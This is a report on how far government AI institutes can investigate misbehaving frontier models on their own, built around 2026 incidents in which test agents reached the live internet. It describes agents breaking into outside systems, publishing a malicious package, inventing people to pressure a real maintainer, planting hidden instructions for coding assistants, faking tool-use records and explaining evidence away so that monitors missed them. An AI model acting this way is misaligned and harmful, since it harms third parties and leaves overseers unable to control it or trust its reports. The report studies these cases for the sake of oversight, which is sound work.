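# The capacity of government AI institutes to investigate a misbehaving frontier model independently

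## The institutes and what an independent investigation is

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the largest. The United States has a smaller centre inside its standards agency, the European Union has an AI Office, and several other countries have similar bodies. They mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The developer, the company that trains the model, usually keeps the model's files and records on its own computers, while customers and most outside testers use the model over the internet.

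Until recently, the institutes mostly measured what a model could do, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a network. In 2026, several AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped their developers' control. Governments then faced the harder question of why a model had done something nobody told it to do. An institute that can answer this only with the developer's help depends on the company whose product is under suspicion.

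### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a meeting in Downing Street earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast their models were improving. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

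The AI Security Institute is legally part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as a research organisation whose task is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe". It has no regulatory power, as The New York Times reported in May 2026, so it cannot fine a developer or order a model off the market. It tests models before and after release, passes its findings to the companies and to British security agencies, and publishes some of them. Some of its research is related to incidents, including studies of how reliably models behave as intended, how people can keep control of a model that does not, and whether a model could copy itself without permission.

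### The US centre and its three names

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 after an executive order from President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Donald Trump repealed that order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, but the institute continued. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and the new name dropped the word "safety". FedScoop judged the body's primary role more or less the same, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible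 Innovation, noted that it would stay inside NIST.

The third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It very probably came from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directed every executive agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its letters, websites, reports and policy documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The link between the order and the centre's name is inferred from their wording and dates. NIST last edited its landing page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), on 30 September, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The change therefore falls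 within those two weeks.

It had no effect on the centre's powers. The order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. In US federal documents since that autumn, "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing.

Those powers are modest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the centre industry's main contact point in government and gives it the job of helping to write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It lists no enforcement power and no duty to investigate incidents. NIST mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by a model only in relation to systems from foreign adversaries.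 CAISSI is best understood as part standards body and part testing laboratory.

### The EU AI Office and the other institutes

The AI Office is a regulator, with legal means of getting information from developers that AISI and CAISI lack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it as one of its own departments in early 2024 to supervise the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

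None of the remaining institutes regulates developers. Japan's, which was set up in February 2024 within a government technology agency, mostly writes guidance, much like a standards body. South Korea's belongs to a state electronics research institute and Singapore's to a university; both do research. Canada's sits under the federal industry ministry and funds research. India's is a network of universities and laboratories. France's is a joint programme in which existing agencies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, evaluate models together. Australia's opened in 2026; it tests models and advises ministers.

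### Testing a model and investigating an incident

A test starts with a question that the testers choose. In the spring of 2026, four AISI researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot would explain how to make anthrax. It refused. According to The New York Times, they then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The result shows what the model can be made to do, and the company can use it to fix the product. Time matters to testers too. AISI published its results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. But a late test does the public little harm unless the model is already on sale.

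An investigation is a search for the cause of an incident that has already happened, and it may begin while the model is still running. Suppose a coding agent deletes the log of its own commands. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a file that the agent read. The person who set the task may have asked it to "clean up" and meant something else. The agent may have learned in training that tidy logs earn better scores, or it may have mistaken the job for a simulation in which its actions had no real consequences. Each explanation needs a different remedy, and only some of them imply that the same model will do it again for other customers. A test result, such as "the model did this in 4 runs out of 100", does not show which explanation is correct.

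In October 2026 three US agencies, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Their central term is the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the action. Investigators therefore cannot call the deleted log a control incident until they have ruled out the attacker's hidden instruction, so they must do much of the diagnosis before they can apply the term. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025),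 a report for the research organisation RAND, covers the more serious cases, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and the consequences could be catastrophic.

Ordinary computer-security procedure is poorly suited to such events. Japan AISI notes in a guide to AI incident response that the standard frameworks handle two problems badly, since the reasons behind a model's decision may be unobservable and its abnormal behaviour may be uncontrollable. An operator who cannot tell how far the trouble reaches may end up switching off everything, even when the original fault was small.

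The United States has not settled who should diagnose a misbehaving model. The October practices assign the collection and analysis of evidence to organisations that train or evaluate agents, which notify the government in the final stage, reporting. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop earlier in the year, quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for NIST and CAISI to help bring AI into incident-response standards. That role involves writing rules for investigations that others carry out. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

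### What there is to examine

A trained model consists of weights, billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and examine its internal workings. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Comparing a series of checkpoints can show when a bad behavior first appeared, which often gives a clue to what caused it.

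When a model runs, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, before producing each word. Researchers can sometimes tell from these what the model is representing, such as whether it treats its situation as a test, even if it writes nothing about this. Reading activations requires access to the model's inner workings, which customers using it over the internet do not have.

The transcript is the full record of one run: the instructions, every file or web page the model read, its reasoning, the commands it gave to its tools and the results that came back. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Many developers show outsiders only a summary of it. Even the complete text is evidence, not proof, of why a model acted, because a model can write one reason and act on another.

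A model's safeguards are the filters and monitors around it that block harmful requests and answers. Developers often switch these off for official testers, who want to know what the model itself can do. An investigator has to establish which safeguards were running at the time of the incident, because the model can behave quite differently without them.

### What makes an investigation independent

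An investigation's independence depends on who supplies the evidence, who chooses the methods, and who decides on publication. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, makes a useful comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls itself, analyses the data, and shares the results with the public. The manufacturer doesn't control the evidence, the methods or publication, whereas the developer of a frontier model can have a say in all three.

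The first issue is evidence. The AI Security Institute describes having "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. Both may be true if companies discuss their general approach but withhold the details. In either case, the developer chooses what to hand over. Few investigations could do without the developer's help, and that help does not undermine them unless the institute has no way of noticing that a record is missing or wrong.

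The choice of methods is easier to overlook. A developer may let an institute question a model but not retrain it or read its activations, or may offer to run the institute's experiments on the developer's machines. The developer then limits the kinds of answer the institute can get, even though the institute chooses the question.

AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. This secrecy alone is little evidence that the institute lacks independence, because a government has its own reasons to withhold dangerous information, such as how to make anthrax. The institute's independence in publishing depends on whether the developer can delay, cut or stop a report that the institute wants to release.

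Independence from the developer is also separate from independence from politicians, so an institute could have all the evidence and still be unable to publish it. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to please the industry.

### Four places where an incident can happen

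An incident can happen on the institute's own systems, as it did at AISI in July 2026, when an agent that testers were running in a closed environment did something outside its task. The institute then has the transcripts and the machines and can study them without anyone's permission, but the developer normally keeps the weights.

A model can also misbehave in a product that the public uses, as when a customer's assistant sends money to the wrong person or an agent damages a company's database. The developer and the customer hold the records, the safeguards were on, and the developer may have updated the model since. An institute can buy access to the same product like anyone else, but without the transcript it has to guess what to repeat.

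Government institutes have the hardest time investigating inside the developer's company, where an unreleased model may misbehave during training or internal use. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, and an institute learns of the misbehavior only if the company or a whistleblower reports it. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, ABC News noted, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

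The last case is a model whose weights anyone can download. An institute can study such a model without the developer's permission, and the US centre has done so with Chinese models. According to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An institute can also run the model for as long as it likes and read its activations. But the developer may still hold the only checkpoints and training records. The transcript of the incident belongs to whoever was running that copy, who may have modified the weights first or may not want to be found.

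## The steps of a diagnosis and who holds what each step needs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests, and each published an account of its investigation. Anthropic's is the better guide to what a diagnosis involves. Its September assessment covered four incidents, for which the company had the transcripts, the models, the training records and plenty of computing power. The work took about seven weeks, and the company still could not name a single root cause in training. An institute with fewer of these resources should expect to learn less, unless the developer provides the rest.

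### The incidents

Both companies were measuring how well their models can hack. They used exercises in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and they had switched off the safeguards that their products use to block hacking.

OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and without internet access. But the agents left one another messages on an internal software server, got onto the internet through flaws in that server, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were looking for help with their tasks, some of which may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents ran on an internal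 research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Anthropic's four incidents happened in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.
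- An internal research model broke into a stranger's system and stopped when it came across the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its own target out of reach, tried repeatedly to end the task, and then broke into a third party's machine. This happened in January 2026, months before the others.

### Learning of the incident and preserving the records

Hugging Face found the intruder without OpenAI's help. It stopped the activity, began reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models, and announced the breach on 16 July. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. A victim can therefore do much of the early work alone, but Hugging Face could not work out from its own systems whose model had attacked it, or why.

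OpenAI had missed several warnings. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Another alert came on 19 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face about some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach and had OpenAI's server name in its own records, according to OpenAI's technical report, so each company had held part of the evidence for days.

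Victims do not always notice an incident. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had detected anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

Once somebody knows about the misbehavior, the transcripts, the server and network logs, and a copy of the exact model need protecting. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised server when it took the server offline on 5 July. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model and its relatives, and two days later it stopped all use of the model. This was sensible containment, but it hindered the diagnosis because nobody could then question or re-run the model. When outside investigators arrived, OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

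The transcripts may also be wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had faked some of the recorded tool use in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts they examined. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests. An investigator would still want to check the transcripts against network logs from machines the agents could not reach.

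Neither company has named a government institute among those it notified. OpenAI's account of its response lists Hugging Face, the maker of the compromised server software, the security firm CrowdStrike, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents, and went public on 30 July. The earliest official notice on record went to the White House. *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Reuters, 23 July 2026) quoted an official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed.

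AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office must have learned of the incidents by the time the companies posted about them publicly. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three of its incidents on 30 July and the fourth in September. The companies may have called the institutes earlier, but nobody has published a record of such a call. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* noted that the Hugging Face incident probably fell below the thresholds in existing reporting laws, which left disclosure to the companies' goodwill. Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to its chief executive to ask for a briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's voluntary framework for powerful models had no process for public incident reporting.

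### Searching the logs for other cases

One incident shows little about how often a behaviour occurs, so the investigator next looks for others. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and left the search to AI agents, which found three incidents within a day.

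In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had agreed to investigate independently, when they noticed runs with internet access that they had previously missed. The January incident was among them. Anthropic's staff found it because an outsider's request for the records made them go through the records again. An institute that can ask for a complete set of transcripts may get some of the benefit of an investigation before it has read any of them.

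Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

That result is good evidence about unauthorised internet access, which the scan was built to find. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that cheats or lies without going online, because such a run might contain nothing for the initial scan to flag. Each new kind of misbehaviour may need its own search, and only the developer has the whole archive. An institute could ask the developer to run a search, but it would see only what that search returned.

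### Reading the chain of thought

Investigators usually begin with the model's actions and the reasoning it wrote between them. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. At one point it wrote that the registry's bot protection looked like the real internet, and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "not okay". It then decided it was probably in a simulation after all and carried on.

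In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning as a report of what the model believed. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves differently from how its makers want. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company no longer thought operational problems fully explained the incidents. In September it withdrew the July view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It blamed its hurry to disclose.

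A simple experiment did much to change the diagnosis. Anthropic took each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about the run led it to explain the evidence away. The internal research model showed the same pattern more weakly, at 66% against 31%.

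If Mythos 5 was only misinformed, a sealed test environment and a clearer prompt would fix most of the problem. If it distorts evidence to finish a task, it may do so wherever a task is hard. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about a model that deletes the code monitoring it, arguing that a simple filter will stop a confused model but not one that means to escape oversight.

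The July explanation was also the easier one for the company to accept. Nothing suggests bad faith, since Anthropic corrected itself publicly and released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. But an institute with only the July post would have had the wrong diagnosis for a month.

An institute that gets only summaries of a model's reasoning may miss important parts of it. In AISI's own July incident, the model that writes the summaries appears to have refused to summarise one passage of Mythos 5's reasoning, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

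### Questioning the model and resampling

An investigator can also question the model at a chosen point in the incident's transcript. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 by cutting the transcript off, adding a message from a human that asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recording many answers. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it conceded in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250 of about 1,880, that share was around 15%, and it later fell close to zero.

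The answers depended on how Anthropic asked, and such testimony is useful mainly for its contradictions. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when promised that the operators would not read the reply. When it conceded some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing anyway, it retracted the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time. Opus 4.7 said it had permission to attack the real company in 75% of its answers, but withdrew the claim every time it was asked who had granted permission.

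Resampling tests what influenced a model's behaviour without relying on testimony. The investigator re-runs the model many times from a point in the transcript, usually after editing the evidence, and counts how often it still takes the harmful action. If the edit changes the count, the edited evidence probably mattered.

Evidence that the internet was real, given just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which the model mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it hardly changed what the model did. It still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Only a flat statement that the host was on the live internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped 90% of runs at once if it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% if the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic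 suspects that the model continues because it has already started.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to being told what was permitted. A registration record showing that the company was genuine made no difference, and about two-thirds of runs still touched the target. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. In this case the model failed to ask about permission, so clear limits on the task would probably help more than a more honest description of the environment.

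In July, Anthropic took some comfort when the research model, its most recent, stopped by itself on recognising a real company. When Anthropic later resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was unusual.

The method has weak points. A Claude model had to invent the outside systems' replies, and the replayed runs began with harmful steps already in the transcript, which may have pushed the model to continue them. AI graders classified most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the individual percentages. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence showed, even though they had all of it.

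An institute has the skills for this work, which resembles the testing it already does. It would need the full transcript, the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched off, and an interface that accepts an edited history, including reasoning the model never wrote. If the model is on sale, the institute might manage a rough version of this work alone. If the model is unreleased, or the developer has cut off access to it, the institute can do none of this work without the developer.

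### Examining activations

Anthropic used two tools to check whether the models internally represented something they did not write. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of plain English. A template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

There were hints that Mythos 5's internal state did not always match what it said. It called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real. Activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common when the model was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%). In 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly described it as making excuses.

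Anthropic calls the findings inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggestive. The autoencoder's descriptions can include false details. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may also just accurately summarize the text, because the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing.

Even with the weights, an institute would need tools prepared for that particular model. Lacking this access would have mattered little in this case, because the main finding of biased reasoning came from the transcripts and the resampling. It could matter more if the tools improve.

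### Tracing the behaviour to training

To prevent a repeat, an investigator has to know where the behaviour came from. Modern models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt huge numbers of tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a badly designed task can reward cheating.

Anthropic searched for the source of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. It tested models going back to the Claude 4 series in 12 invented situations, and compared early, middle and late checkpoints of its two newest models. It also had AI classifiers read samples from the training runs. Mild versions of the biased reasoning, such as a model arguing its way around an instruction, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes but did not become more common during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that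 the setting was simulated. Anthropic thinks models may learn from this to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, but it found no definitive cause.

The search uncovered a decision that no outsider could have guessed from the model's behaviour. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it to accept failure when something legitimately blocks its way. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. When it later trained a copy on a wider set of them, the copy scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, against 4.1 for the released model.

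OpenAI gives a more definite account of its research model. The company reviewed millions of training and test runs and found that elaborate cheating and forbidden messages between agents both increased during one training run that contributed to the model. It says training then reinforced the cheating, and that this may have contributed to what happened in July. It believes the messaging grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

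Tracing a behaviour to its causes in training is the step of a diagnosis that the developer controls most. It requires checkpoints, the training tasks, records of individual episodes, and enough computing power to retrain a model with something changed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days inside OpenAI under terms that excluded investigating how the behaviour had arisen in training.

### Testing a fix or a monitor

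A diagnosis should let investigators predict what change would make the behaviour rarer. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran several models through them. In an exercise that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which inflates the measured rates. The newer models did harm only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true in these tests. Nobody yet knows how they would behave on the real internet with equally mixed signals. Anthropic also says it can't be sure how precisely the tests rank its models.

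Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions. The search of the logs may have the same weakness, since a Claude model also read those, though the search did find the Mythos 5 incident again.

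OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Both companies tested their repairs against incidents they already understood, which is an easier test than the next incident will be.

Institutes are better placed at this step than at any other. They can write their own scenarios, run them on any model on sale, and choose situations the developer has not prepared for. However, they cannot test a company's internal monitors without its help. They also need the original model for comparison, and it may no longer be available.

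### Who holds what

For a model whose weights the developer keeps, and an outsider with access only to the public product, the position is as follows.

| Step | What it needs | Who holds it | Could an outsider do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the incident and preserve the records | Alerts, server and network logs, transcripts, a copy of the exact model | The developer, or whoever was running the model; a victim has traces of the damage | Only if the outsider was running the model or was the victim |
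| Search the logs for other cases | The complete archive of transcripts, including training and outside tests | The developer; testing partners may have some | No |
| Read the chain of thought | Transcripts with the full reasoning | The developer; customers and testers often get a summary | Partly, or fully if the developer publishes the transcript |
| Question the model and resample | The full transcript, the same model version and safeguard settings, an interface that accepts edited histories | The developer | Roughly, for a model on sale; not for an unreleased or locked one |
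| Examine activations | The weights, and tools prepared for that model | The developer | No |
| Trace the behaviour to training | Checkpoints, training tasks, episode records, computing power for retraining | The developer | No |
| Test a fix or a monitor | Realistic scenarios, the old and new models, the monitor itself | Anyone can write scenarios; the developer has the old model and the internal monitors | Partly: it can test models on sale, but not internal monitors |

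## The UK institute's investigation of its own July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were searching their own logs, the AI Security Institute found that models it was testing on its own machines had targeted strangers on the internet. It published an account of what the agents did within a week of discovering the incident, and within three months it had an explanation, backed by experiments, of why the worst of them did it. This is the only well-documented case so far of a government institute diagnosing a misbehaving frontier model.

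### Detection and containment

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for the same kind of hacking exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Its researchers ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and had deliberately given the agents an internet connection because a human attacker would have one.

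On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all the runs, isolated the machines and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, put the time from alert to containment at roughly one hour.

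That is quick, but the agents had been acting on the live internet since 25 July. AISI had no monitor watching the test as it ran. Its general network monitoring picked up this agent because the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and one working over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The containment may also have made little difference to the worst run. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), that run ended when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process.

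### What the transcripts held

AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent first tried methods it was allowed to use, and they failed. It then concluded, without checking properly, that its target got software from GitHub, and it chose a project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. It submitted malicious code, invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When reviewers objected, it called the problem an honest mistake and tried to put the code back. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted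 that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Some of the 10 runs may therefore have gone wrong partly because an earlier run had.

AISI then checked its earlier tests for similar behaviour it had missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had so far scanned around 40,000 transcripts, close to four million messages. The transcripts cover only AISI's own tests, so the scan could not find anything the same models had done for customers or inside the companies.

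The August explanation dealt mostly with the set-up. The task was hard, the agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. Some prompts also mistakenly prohibited the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such a prompt, according to XenoSpectrum. The mistake does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved when their instructions were sound.

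AISI left open whether the agents had believed they were in a simulation, saying its evidence so far was mixed. This caution proved sounder than Anthropic's first judgment on the same question, made five days earlier.

### From summaries to the full reasoning

AISI's record of the worst run contained summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, but the summarising model had apparently refused to write one of them. When AISI later replayed the incident with summaries switched on, refusals also appeared in 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model. If the summariser caused the refusals, as AISI thinks, the gaps are probably where the reasoning is most alarming, because a cautious summariser would be likely to refuse those passages.

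Six AISI researchers published the institute's alignment report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October. They had the full chain of thought for every model they analysed, including OpenAI's. AISI and Anthropic had agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked from copies without the sensitive information. All the results in the report are based on the unredacted versions.

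Even then, Mythos 5 completed only 100 runs with the full reasoning text in AISI's largest experiment, compared with 500 with summarised reasoning. AISI used the 500 runs to measure how often the model misbehaved and the 100 to analyse what it was thinking. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless call the chain of thought crucial to understanding the incident at all.

### Editing the model's notes

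An agent on a long task eventually produces more text than it can take in at once. It then writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that, a step known as compaction. The summary acts as the agent's memory. AISI took Mythos 5's summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue.

Mythos 5 had described real people in its notes as "personas", so the AISI researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones. The model had written down a guess as fact and later had mostly its notes to rely on, which may be part of why the mistake lasted for days.

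They then made up to 16 further edits, each making it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For example, one edit added that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and another that the task had never mentioned the account. AISI ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. Each run lasted up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the replies of outside systems, so nothing reached the internet. AISI counted an attack as continuing if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. Separately, AISI stopped at the same point and asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

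After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run. AISI then added a section to the notes ordering it not to attack, and it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

A model that was merely misinformed should have stopped once it had the right information, so the experiment counts heavily against the innocent explanation. Its weakness is that the information appeared in the model's own notes. Operators normally set limits in their instructions to an agent, and a model may treat its notes as less binding. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this but still find the three runs concerning.

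Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depends on the question. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found clear evidence of a gap in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because the model suspected a simulation so often that the researchers did not trust the result.

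### How Mythos 5 justified itself

AISI also examined how Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 arguments that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the organisers because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In 12% of answers, the model treated the year, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026.

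Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than any other model AISI tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All of the bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They think the motive was probably to finish the task, but admit that this is difficult to establish.

Another explanation is that a model trained on thousands of staged exercises might simply expect everything in an exercise to be staged, and interpret each new clue that way. This would also produce one-sided arguments. It fits less well with a model that says a real person would be hurt and attacks anyway, and it fits badly with how the model's answers changed during the attack. AISI questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits. The longer it had been attacking, the more often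 it said that the maintainer was simulated, and the more bad arguments it gave.

New evidence did not justify the growing confidence. AISI had Claude Opus 5 judge whether what the agent saw during each run made a link between the maintainer and the exercise more or less likely. Opus 5 found that the evidence counted against a link in 18 runs, was neutral in 6, and supported a link in 1. AISI gave it only the agent's commands and their results, leaving out Mythos 5's reasoning. This was sensible because that reasoning could mislead a model that read it, as Anthropic had found with its monitor.

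Much of this still depends on trusting the reasoning and answers of the model under investigation. AISI lists this as a limitation and knows of no clear way to verify either. The runs that continued after the edits are the stronger evidence because the researchers could count the model's actions in them.

### One hundred simulated scenarios

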